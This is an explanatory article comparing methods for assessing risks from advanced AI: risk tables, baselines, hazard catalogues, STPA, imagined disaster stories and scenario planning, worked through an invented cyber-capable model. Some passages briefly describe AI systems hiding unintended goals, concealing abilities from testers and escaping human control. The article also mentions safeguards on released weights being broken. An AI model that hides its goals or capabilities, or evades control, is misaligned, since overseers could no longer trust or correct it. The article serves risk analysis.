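# How to assess the risks of advanced AI: scenario planning, capability analysis and ethical evaluation compared

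## What a risk assessment of an AI system has to answer

A risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out, before someone makes a decision, what harm could follow from it and whether that harm is worth accepting. Engineers carry out such assessments for reactors and aircraft, banks for their investments, and governments for floods and epidemics. Developers of advanced AI now do the same for general-purpose systems, which one company trains and millions of people use for their own purposes. They usually do so when they have a new model to release, know something of what it can do, and must decide who may use it and on what terms. Lawmakers in the European Union and California call for such assessments but leave the method largely open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus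 on best practice either.

### The four questions

Much of safety engineering still follows a scheme that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, set out for readers who were mostly arguing about nuclear power. An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad the consequences would be. The analyst then draws up a table in which each line holds one thing that could happen (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x). The risk R is the whole table:

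R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that shuts 1,000 hospitals and the certainty of an attack that shuts one both give a product of one hospital, yet no health ministry would prepare for them in the same way. They also added a last line to the table for everything that nobody has thought of, and gave it its own probability. They did this in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis from 1975, who had complained that a list of accidents is never complete.

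Probability in this scheme measures what the analyst knows, so two honest people can see different risks in the same act. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He saw no risk in reaching in for the post, but anyone who knew about the snake saw a serious one. There is a similar difference in knowledge between a developer that has tested its model for months and a hospital that has never heard of the model.

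A fourth question is whether a risk is acceptable, and Kaplan and Garrick thought that people usually phrase it badly. They argued that no risk is acceptable by itself, because a rational person takes one on only for the benefit that comes with it. Even then, the risk is unacceptable if another option brings the same benefit with less risk. It is more sensible to ask what the options are and what costs, benefits and risks each one has.

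That reasoning suits a person who both bears the risk and gets the benefit, as a mountaineer does. With an AI release, the developer and its customers tend to get much of the benefit, while some of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use the system. The fourth question therefore has to include "to whom?". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI standards already tell assessors to look beyond customers and suppliers to affected communities and society at large, though it finds the methods for involving those people limited or little used.

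### An invented case with three options

Suppose that a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. (The developer, the model and all numbers attached to them are invented.) Companies and public bodies could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems and repair them. Criminals could use it to find the same weaknesses first. The developer is choosing between three options:

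- **Option A:** access for vetted users only, such as security firms and operators of essential services.
- **Option B:** full public release, with every feature open to anyone.
- **Option C:** public release with the strongest cyber features restricted, and with triggers for tightening agreed in advance. A trigger is an event, written down before the launch, that obliges the developer to narrow access.

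Option A keeps the model from most criminals, but also from the small hospital that has no security staff and would not get through the vetting. Option B helps both defenders and attackers the most. It is also the hardest to reverse, because attackers will still know about the flaws they found after the developer closes access. Option C depends on whether the restrictions hold and whether the developer acts when a trigger occurs. Option A has risks too, because flaws that nobody finds stay unfixed, and Kaplan and Garrick insisted that inaction needs a risk analysis as much as action does.

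### Hazard, risk and the path between them

A hazard is a source of possible harm. Risk is the harm that could follow from the hazard, together with how likely and how severe it is. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. In the invented case, the hazard is the model's skill at finding flaws. The risk depends on who gets the model, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves.

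This distinction matters because developers mostly measure the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at tests of what a model can do. In their account, a capability score can be an input to a risk model but not its output, because it isn't expressed in units of harm or likelihood.

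A harm pathway is the chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. In the invented case, a criminal group gains access to the model and uses it to find a flaw in software that a hospital uses. The group breaks in before the hospital has repaired the flaw, and the records system goes down. Surgeons postpone operations, and a patient comes to harm. The chain can break at any link, and a careful description of the pathway marks the safeguards that might break it.

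Criminals attacked hospitals before the model existed, so an assessment needs a baseline, which is the level of risk without the system. Marginal risk is what the system adds. If there would be 100 serious break-ins a year without the model and 105 with it (invented figures), the baseline is 100 and the marginal risk is five. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creates a new one, such as a system that escapes human control. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a five per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a five per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

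The baseline is hard to choose. It could be a world with no AI, a world with the developer's own previous model, or a world with whatever competitors have already released. The US telecommunications agency NTIA studied models whose weights (the numerical parameters that make a model run) are public, and compared them both with closed models and with other technologies. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use several different baselines and warn that danger can build up unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose there are 100 break-ins a year, and six models come out in turn, each adding five to the yearly total. If each developer takes the world just before its own release as the baseline, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of five, although the total has risen to 130. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also rejects a baseline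 that includes every model already available, because some of those models spread widely without adequate safeguards.

One way to stop the baseline from drifting is to fix it at attackers who make little or no use of AI, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) does. This baseline will get harder to apply. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt AI tools in ways that outsiders cannot see. Even a good baseline describes only the world on the day of release, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that comparing a model with public weights against it does not settle how much harm the model could cause later.

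### Two meanings of "scenario"

Writers on risk use the word "scenario" in two different senses. For Kaplan and Garrick, a scenario was one line of the table, such as a pipe break in a reactor. Touzet and colleagues keep that sense when they define a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. "Risk scenario" here means the same as "harm pathway", and an analyst can try to put a probability on each step.

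Planners also use "scenario" to mean a coherent account of how the world might develop. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), a government summary of an international scientific review, offers starting points for three: by 2030 progress in AI could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Planners use a future scenario like these to test a decision. It leads to no particular harm and needs no probability. The hospital pathway is possible in any of the three futures, but it may be much easier to follow if comparable models are cheap and widely available than if the developer's model remains exceptional.

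The two are easy to confuse in the literature, which generally uses "scenario building" to mean mapping out how harm could occur and "scenario planning" to mean exploring possible futures.

### The stages of risk management and the methods that serve them

Standards bodies have arranged this work into stages. Ziosi and colleagues follow ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, which begins with planning, when the assessor sets the scope and decides how to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The invented developer would do this before it saw any test results, so that it could not adjust the criteria to suit them. It would then identify risks by listing hazards and how they could lead to harm, and analyse those risks by estimating how likely and how severe each harm is. In the evaluation stage, it would compare the findings with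 the criteria from the planning stage. In the treatment stage, it would change the risk, for instance by restricting a feature or monitoring its use. The risk that remains is called residual risk. Monitoring and review continue throughout, and the assessor returns to an earlier stage when new evidence appears.

ISO 31000 suits AI poorly in one respect: it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a developer could list lost market share as a risk alongside harm to patients. Ziosi et al. and Touzet et al. both prefer ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide that defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

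Four families of method supply the answers that these stages call for.

| Method | Question it answers | What it could tell the invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | Would the decision still be a good one if the world developed differently? | Option C works while few rivals have similar models, and loses its point once an unrestricted equal appears |
| Capability analysis | What can the system do when someone makes it try? | The model finds serious flaws that experienced reviewers missed |
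| Quantitative risk modelling | How likely is each harm, and how large? | A range for the extra break-ins per year under each option, and for their cost |
| Ethical evaluation | Who gains, who is harmed, and is the risk acceptable to them? | Small hospitals carry much of the risk under B and get little of the protection under A |

A method can contribute to more than one stage. Capability analysis helps identify hazards and then provides evidence for estimating likelihood. Ethical evaluation shares its name with the evaluation stage, but much of it has to happen during planning, because that is when the developer decides whose losses count.

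Assessments can also express likelihood in words or in numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts qualitative assessments, which generally end in adjectives such as "small", with quantitative ones, which compute both the probability and the consequences of failure. Murray and colleagues favour numbers partly because others can check them later. If yearly losses stay flat, a forecast of ten times the damage is plainly wrong, but a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. However, readers tend to trust precise figures even when the assumptions behind them are weak.

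The methods also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues argue that estimates give an incomplete picture of the risk without pathways, and that people need estimates as well as pathways to compare options. Jackson and colleagues find that separate teams often work on the pathways and the estimates, so analysts quantify whatever they happen to have data for.

### Why methods from nuclear power and aviation need changing

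Older safety-critical industries seem a natural source of methods for assessing AI. The Reactor Safety Study broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them using fault and event trees, which are diagrams of how failures join and what follows from them. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can argue for such a figure because they know the parts of an aircraft, have records of how often those parts fail, and can say in advance what counts as failure.

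A general-purpose AI model is harder to assess than a reactor because it has no short list of functions, and so no short list of failures. A reactor becomes dangerous when something breaks, but a model can also do harm while working well, as in the hospital pathway, which begins with the model doing what it is good at. Developers cannot make up for this by inspecting the design, because training fits billions of internal values to data and leaves no blueprint that explains what each of them does.

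The settings in which AI is used are open-ended too. A reactor stays on its site under trained operators, whereas users connect a released model to other software and give it tasks that its developer never tried. Touzet and colleagues doubt that behaviour in the laboratory can give certainty about behaviour elsewhere. A new model, or better tools around an old one, can also suddenly change the odds that an analyst has just estimated. AI has no failure records like those that other industries took decades to collect, and records collected over that long would describe systems that few people still used.

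Human behaviour is the biggest problem for the arithmetic, because an attacker, unlike a pump, can study the safety system. Touzet and colleagues note that a hundred failed attempts inform the next one, so treating attempts as independent makes eventual success look too unlikely. In an invented example, 100 independent attempts each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If the attacker learns, and the chance for each attempt rises by 0.1 percentage points after every failure, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. Defenders also learn, possibly with the same model, which lowers the attacker's chance of success by an amount that is just as hard to know.

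The older industries assess risk in different ways. Nuclear regulators combine probabilities with pass-or-fail tests against a fixed set of severe accidents. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not use probabilities to certify vessels, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues would like AI to have both kinds of assurance, but they concede that hard guarantees are mostly unattainable while the inner workings of models remain opaque.

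Much of the discipline does carry over: breaking a pathway into steps, questioning experts by a fixed procedure where data are missing, and reporting a range instead of a single number. Murray and colleagues built their method from these techniques and tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where they can count the harm in dollars. They do not claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as job losses.

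## Finding what could go wrong

The answer to Kaplan and Garrick's first question, what can go wrong, limits how good the answers to their other questions can be. Analysts estimate likelihoods only for the pathways they have listed, testers design tests around those pathways, and an ethical review covers only the people those pathways affect. Suppose the invented developer lists attacks on hospitals but overlooks the volunteers who maintain some of the free software that hospitals run. Once the model is public, its users send these volunteers thousands of reports of flaws, many of them mistaken, and the volunteers fall behind on important repairs. Nobody at the developer has measured that burden, and no trigger in Option C responds to it. A better estimate for the hospital pathway would not reveal the omission. Kaplan and Garrick added a line to the list for unimagined events, but although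 the developer can give that line a probability, it doesn't identify anything to test or guard against.

### Published catalogues

The quickest way to begin is to read existing lists of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that gathers risks from published classifications. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 sources, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The first release, in August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 sources (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

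An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), explains how the team built the database. They searched academic databases, asked the people who wrote the classifications they found to suggest others, and followed citations in both directions. They copied each risk as its source presented it, then sorted the risks in two ways. The first scheme is causal and records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after deployment. The second sorts the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

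Under "cyberattacks", the invented developer would find the hospital pathway it already had. It would learn more from headings it would otherwise have had no reason to check. "Overreliance and unsafe use" might lead it to think of a hospital that scans its systems with the model, gets a clean result and cancels its usual security review. The causal scheme would prompt it to look for risks before release as well as after, and to consider a model that damages a real company's systems during testing. The catalogue covers risks before deployment thinly. In the version with 1,612 risks from 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues placed 62 per cent after deployment and only 13 per cent before it.

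None of the 65 documents covered all 24 subdomains. The broadest covered 19 and the average was eight. Some gaps are deliberate, since a classification of risks from robots doesn't need to cover other risks, but a developer that used a single published list would probably still miss most of the subdomains. The number of entries under a heading reflects how often people have written about a risk, not how dangerous it is, and several entries may describe the same risk. An entry such as "cyberattacks" names only a general category, so the developer still has to work out who does what to whom.

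### From the system outwards, and from the harm back

A developer can also begin with its own system. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, sort what an assessor should examine into four categories, which they call aspects:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as recognise patterns or plan.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about a field, such as software flaws or human psychology.
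- **Affordances** are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as a connection to other software.
- **Impact domains** are the places where harm finally lands: individuals, society or the natural world.

Pathways start in one of the first three categories and end in an impact domain. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, on the framework's website, explains that assessors work from both ends because the middle of a pathway is often uncertain. Working forwards, the hypothetical developer would ask who could use the model's knowledge of hospital software, and for what. Working backwards, it would start with a patient whose operation a hospital has postponed and ask what could have caused the delay. The cause could lie in the hospital's own records system, or in a laboratory or scheduling company that serves forty hospitals. The developer might never have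 thought of the laboratory or scheduling company by considering the model alone.

Since nobody can follow every pathway, Wisakanto and colleagues propose what they call bottleneck analysis. The assessor holds every aspect fixed except one, raises that one to the highest level plausible for the system, and looks for harms that become possible. Suppose the model's knowledge stayed the same, but it could work unattended for a week instead of an hour. A criminal group could then use it to attack hundreds of small hospitals that previously took too much work to target. Assessors also look at how aspects combine, because two that seem tolerable separately may be dangerous together.

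For each aspect, Wisakanto and colleagues consider harm from competence and harm from incompetence. The model might find a flaw for a criminal, or it might propose a repair that crashes the records system. Both kinds of harm could also combine if the model were excellent at finding flaws but poor at recognising which systems its user had permission to touch. They observe that ordinary measures such as accuracy detect incompetence fairly easily. Harm from competence is harder to foresee, and they expect it to be larger.

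The framework favours breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" often helps more than a precise answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible for a first search, but the website's page on *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that ready-made categories and examples may anchor assessors' thinking, and that a thorough assessment takes time and expertise that smaller organisations may lack. The same page rates the framework as the most balanced of the methods it compares, but the framework's own developers gave it that rating.

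### Unsafe interactions between working parts

Harm can occur even when every part does what its makers intended. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, proposed that safety arises from the way people, machines and organisations control one another. She and a colleague later built a method on that idea, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

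1. The analysts decide which losses matter, mark out the part of the system that someone can control, and list the hazardous states it could get into.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with instructions running down and information running back up.
3. They examine how each instruction could be unsafe: if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they should not, or if it comes at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong length of time.
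4. They work out what could bring that about, such as missing information or a mistaken belief about how the system works.

Rismani and colleagues applied these steps to three AI systems: an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that a doctor who trusts the sepsis alarm too much or misreads it could misdiagnose a baby, even though the model alone might pass an audit. They also noticed that if a hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, a system meant to advise them in effect controls them. With the image generators, information had no way to pass between the people who assembled the training data and those who built the model. In all three cases, retraining, updates or new uses could outpace safeguards, a danger that analysts of machines with fixed abilities do not usually consider.

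The study is good evidence that the method works on AI systems, but it does not show how much the method misses. The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values and assumptions affect the result.

In the invented case, a diagram of Option C would expose a weakness that no test of the model could find. The developer has promised to narrow access if criminals use the model in a serious attack. A hospital under attack calls the police and its insurer, but has no reason to call the developer because it does not know which tools the attackers used. Even though the restrictions work and the staff follow the rules, the developer does not narrow access because it never learns that its model was used.

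### Detailed stories of harm

The approaches above all draw on something that already exists, whether a catalogue, a model or an organisation. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a disaster that has not happened. They divide catastrophic events into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has yet thought of. They aim to imagine events in the last group before they happen, and so counter what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

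One proposal for AI is based on American terrorism insurance, where a government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a precisely described imaginary attack. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurance firm, would write a detailed account of one AI catastrophe. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. They would also update their estimates for events that really occur. The agency would combine the figures, publish them with the story, and repeat the process with a new story.

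A useful story has to identify the actors and what each of them does, and give enough context for someone to estimate the cost of the damage. It should also include points where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. For the invented case, an author might describe an attack, just before a public holiday, on the scheduling company that serves forty hospitals. The company has a repair ready but is waiting until after the holiday to install it. An underwriter would want to know how many hospitals depend on that company, and the developer could ask whether an earlier warning would have persuaded the company to install the repair sooner.

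The mathematics shows why an omission matters so much. In the simplest version, total losses up to time t are the sum of the losses from each event that has occurred by then:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. An analyst who has records of only small events will misjudge how large Z can be. Suppose, using invented figures, that recorded attacks on hospitals cost $20 million a year, and that underwriters estimate the attack on the scheduling company has a one per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $5 billion. Including that attack adds $50 million to the average yearly loss, bringing it to $70 million, three and a half times the recorded figure.

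Carpenter and colleagues claim that repeated rounds produce more complete and better calibrated estimates than observed events alone. They also think the process can restrain pessimism, because a far-fetched disaster gets a low probability once someone has to assess it in detail. These claims rest on a mathematical model, not a trial with working underwriters. In the model, they assume that nobody forgets an imagined event and that every story contains all the detail an underwriter needs. They also compare the process with a weak baseline that uses no imagination.

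### Choosing which pathways to pursue

A thorough search turns up more pathways than anyone can study, so the developer has to choose which to pursue. It can start with a rough ranking by severity and plausibility and assign likelihood bands later. MIT publishes expert views on which AI risks would do the most severe harm and who is most vulnerable, which may help with this ranking. A severe pathway should stay on the list even if it looks unlikely. In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, assessors produce a summary that shows the highest risk in each group of aspects, so that a severe risk isn't obscured by many mild ones.

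The developer should also check that the chosen pathways differ from one another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions that can serve as a checklist: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the system succeeds or fails, whether humans or AI cause the harm, whether one agent or several are involved, whether causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or indirect. If all ten of the developer's pathways involve a criminal who deliberately uses a capable model against a single victim, they may be versions of the same pathway. Including the overworked volunteers would add more variety than including another criminal, though the choice of criminals and targets needs its own analysis.

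A vivid story can distort the choice because it tends to feel likely, although each added detail can only make the whole story less probable. Carpenter and colleagues' advice to keep storytellers and underwriters independent is a sensible precaution. Data can also mislead. The developer can easily count the model's false alarms, and may therefore give them more attention than a skilful misuse that left no records.

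It is harder to spot when a developer chooses pathways out of habit. Chin selected three of his six catastrophic risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control) because leading developers already build their capability tests around them. That is reasonable for a paper about commonly discussed risks, but a developer that chose its pathways this way would only confirm its existing priorities. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly argue that developers' safety policies often concentrate on misuse and a few technical capabilities, and overlook harms that spread through society or arise when several systems interact. If the developer wrote down every pathway it set aside and why, an outsider could at least challenge the choice.

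### The completeness problem

None of these methods can show that a list of risks is complete. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they leave assessors to extend the lower levels of their taxonomy. Rismani and colleagues likewise say that the causes of harm they found are not exhaustive. Partial remedies exist, but there is little evidence for them.

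One way to find what could go wrong is to have several teams search separately. Rismani and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing diverse analysts and comparing their lists. Outsiders can be especially useful for finding what Wisakanto and colleagues call unknown knowns, which are dangers that someone understands but the assessment has overlooked. For example, a hospital technician may know that the backups have never worked, but nobody at the developer has asked.

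The overlap between lists also hints at how many pathways are missing. Suppose two teams find 20 pathways each and five appear on both lists (invented figures). The second team has found a quarter of the first team's pathways. If it found a quarter of all pathways, there are about 80 in total, of which the two teams together have found 35. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every pathway was equally easy to find. In practice both teams will probably spot the obvious ones, so the true total is likely to be higher. If both teams started from the same catalogue, a large overlap doesn't show that they found most of the pathways.

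Open-ended testing, in which people probe a model without a fixed script, can reveal behaviour that nobody had listed. But Carpenter and colleagues note that it is limited by the testers' imagination and may miss abilities that a system conceals. A failed attempt to make a model do something harmful doesn't prove that the model can't do it, so testing can't show that the list is complete.

Some assessors now use language models to suggest hazards, which has its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool and identifies ways it could mislead its users. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system being analysed, or the tool could issue a report before errors were resolved.

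Records of real incidents are the best way to check whether a list omits something that already happens. Two classifications that the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025 came from such records, one from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and the other from 135 incidents with chatbots. If an incident matches no pathway on the developer's list, the list was incomplete. Finding no such incident is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because many failures never become public and a new model may do things that no earlier one could.

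The developer therefore has to decide with an incomplete list. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample margin in the risk estimate for unforeseen dangers. The possibility of unlisted harms is also an argument against Option B, since a full release is the hardest to reverse if one appears. Under Option C, the developer could add a trigger for any serious incident that fits none of its pathways, which would require it to narrow access while it worked out what it had missed. The trigger would work only if someone had already arranged for the developer to be told of such incidents.

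## Scenario planning: testing decisions against several futures

Every pathway on the developer's list assumes certain conditions in the wider world. An attack on a hospital is less of a danger if defenders fix flaws faster than criminals can use them, and more of a danger if any criminal can download an equally good model. The developer can't find out which conditions will hold by testing its model for another month. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when analysts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of outcomes. Analysts can still examine how each option would turn out in several futures.

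### How the British government builds its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, has built two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It made the first in 2023, in time for an international summit on AI safety, and published it in April 2025. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June, updates that set and explains how the team first worked, with help from more than 70 experts:

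1. The team picked out the critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the future and whose course is very uncertain. It settled on five: what AI systems can do, who has access to them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate.
2. For each factor it wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Two outcomes for each of five factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
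3. It compared every outcome with every other and struck out combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
4. It wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

The consistency check in the third step is faster than it sounds because planners compare outcomes in pairs. If they decide that AI cannot both remain weak and run most of the economy, for example, they can remove eight of the 32 combinations at once. Planners don't consider likelihood in the vote that follows, so a future's place in the final five doesn't mean that anyone expects it.

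For the 2026 edition the team kept the same factors but separated job losses from adoption, which makes six. It rewrote the evidence and all the narratives, and added a fairly favourable future called Augmented Growth. The team behind GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first edition, had deliberately left out any future that was largely benign. Both editions score each scenario from 1 to 5 on every factor. The scores are relative: even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. These are the new scores:

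| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies compete at the forefront and anyone can use the best systems. A high score for security means that systems act as intended and malicious use is rarer and less severe.

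Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but a hospital would fare very differently in them. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, models with public weights have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, users can easily remove their safeguards, and attackers generally outpace defenders. A developer that considered only how fast AI improves would miss the difference between these two futures. In Take-Off, leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most advanced one hides goals its makers never intended, and the main developers have stopped publishing weights.

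GO-Science gives no likelihoods for these scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and work out what would change.

It recommends three exercises. The main one is stress-testing, in which a team checks its plan against every future, asking where the plan fails, who gains or loses, and what to change now. In Open Frontier, the invented developer would find that the restrictions under Option C protect hospitals less, because criminals can turn to other models. It could respond by helping hospitals repair their software before such models appear. The second exercise, backcasting, starts from a future the team wants, such as one in which hospitals repair serious flaws within days, and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The third is to add a shock, which might be a failed policy, the end of a familiar trend,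 or an event nobody expected. For the developer, an obvious shock would be someone getting around its restrictions a week after launch.

GO-Science also wants users to decide what to measure to tell which future is approaching. In the invented case, the gap between the best public-weight models and the best closed ones would be a good sign to watch. If the gap closed quickly, the developer would know that Open Frontier was approaching and that its own restrictions were losing their value.

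### Other ways to build a set of futures

The simplest design is a grid. Planners take the two uncertainties that matter most, draw them as crossing lines, and get four futures, one in each corner. A small team can do this in an afternoon and remember the result, but the grid leaves out every other uncertainty. On a grid of capability against international cooperation, Slow Burn and Open Frontier would sit almost side by side, and the grid would not show the difference in security that matters so much to the hospital.

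The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has described four scenarios to 2030 that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses, from a stall to an acceleration. Analysts can readily compare such scenarios with new measurements of what AI can do, but the scenarios are less useful to a developer whose main worry is who else will have a similar model.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and by whether one actor or several lead development. According to its methodology page, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine that could change important decisions and were reasonably independent. It treated each of the nine as true or false, which allows 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then discarded the combinations it found inconsistent,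 implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it revised with outside experts.

Branching stories are useful for studying how a decision can go wrong over time. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the Centre for Future Generations endings, a company publishes the weights of a powerful model with new protection against tampering, but holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. The protection works at first, but then a research collective breaks it, versions without safeguards spread online, and ransomware hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Nobody can recall the weights. The invented developer keeps its own weights under Option C and could still narrow access, but it should consider that people in this story came to trust the safeguards shortly before they failed.

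The Centre also quantified its scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing later in both. The team considers the differences between the curves more informative than any single value.

A single detailed narrative is the opposite extreme from the grid. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows one main course of events, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. It gives dates and figures, so readers can check it against events, which they can hardly do with a grid. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and later estimates were higher.

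Kokotajlo's own expectations moved as well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in late 2025 he shifted his estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 2027 to about 2030. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Their review, for the American research organisation RAND, treats the three-year difference as of little practical consequence. That may be right for a government that has to prepare either way, but three more years would be worth a great deal to hospitals with old software to replace. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers checked and revised it. It is a good guide to the arguments, but adds no new data.)

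### Testing the three options

To see how a set of futures can guide a choice, suppose that the invented developer scores each option in three of GO-Science's futures. The scores are invented too. They stand for the total loss, counting both the harm from misuse and the harm from flaws that nobody repairs, so lower is better. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss that any option has in the same future:

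regret(option, future) = loss(option, future) − smallest loss in that future

| Option | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vetted users only | 4 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (0) | 3 |
| B: full public release | 1 (0) | 9 (3) | 12 (7) | 7 |
| C: restricted release with triggers | 2 (1) | 7 (1) | 6 (1) | 1 |

Option B does best in Slow Burn, where defenders make good use of the model and attackers gain little. Option A does best in the other two futures. Option C is never the best, but it is never more than one point behind. Under a rule called minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. C's restrictions put it two points ahead of B in Open Frontier, where attackers have other models to use, and six points ahead in Take-Off, where models with public weights lag further behind.

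A more pessimistic rule would consider only the largest possible loss under each option. That loss is 6 under A, 12 under B and 7 under C, so the rule favours A. The reason is Open Frontier, a future in which every option goes badly. Minimax regret counts only the losses that a different choice would have avoided, which seems fairer to someone who has to make the choice.

However, adding an option that nobody is going to choose can change which of the other options minimax regret picks. Suppose the developer thinks of Option D, which combines vetted access with an expensive programme to repair hospital software, and scores it 7, 2 and 6. The smallest loss in Open Frontier falls from 6 to 2, so the largest regrets become 4 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and 6 for D. The rule now picks A over C, although the losses under A and C have not changed. A developer that uses the rule should therefore settle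 its list of options first, and be suspicious if someone adds a new one late in the discussion.

Scenario planning provides only the columns of this table. To fill in the losses, a real developer would need tests of its model and evidence about attackers and their targets. It would also have to ask, as GO-Science advises, whether its own release makes one of the futures more likely. The table assumes it doesn't. If a full release prompted rivals to publish the weights of similar models, Option B would help bring about Open Frontier, one of the two futures in which it does badly.

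### Whether to put probabilities on scenarios

Now suppose the developer is fairly sure AI progress will slow, and gives Slow Burn a probability of 0.9 and the other two futures 0.05 each. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.05 × 12 = 1.95 for Option B, 4.15 for A and 2.45 for C. Option B now has the lowest expected loss, even though it had by far the largest regret.

Whether planners should use probabilities matters a good deal. GO-Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. The Centre for Future Generations considered using them but decided against it, because it wanted readers to take each future seriously and study the decisions that lead to it.

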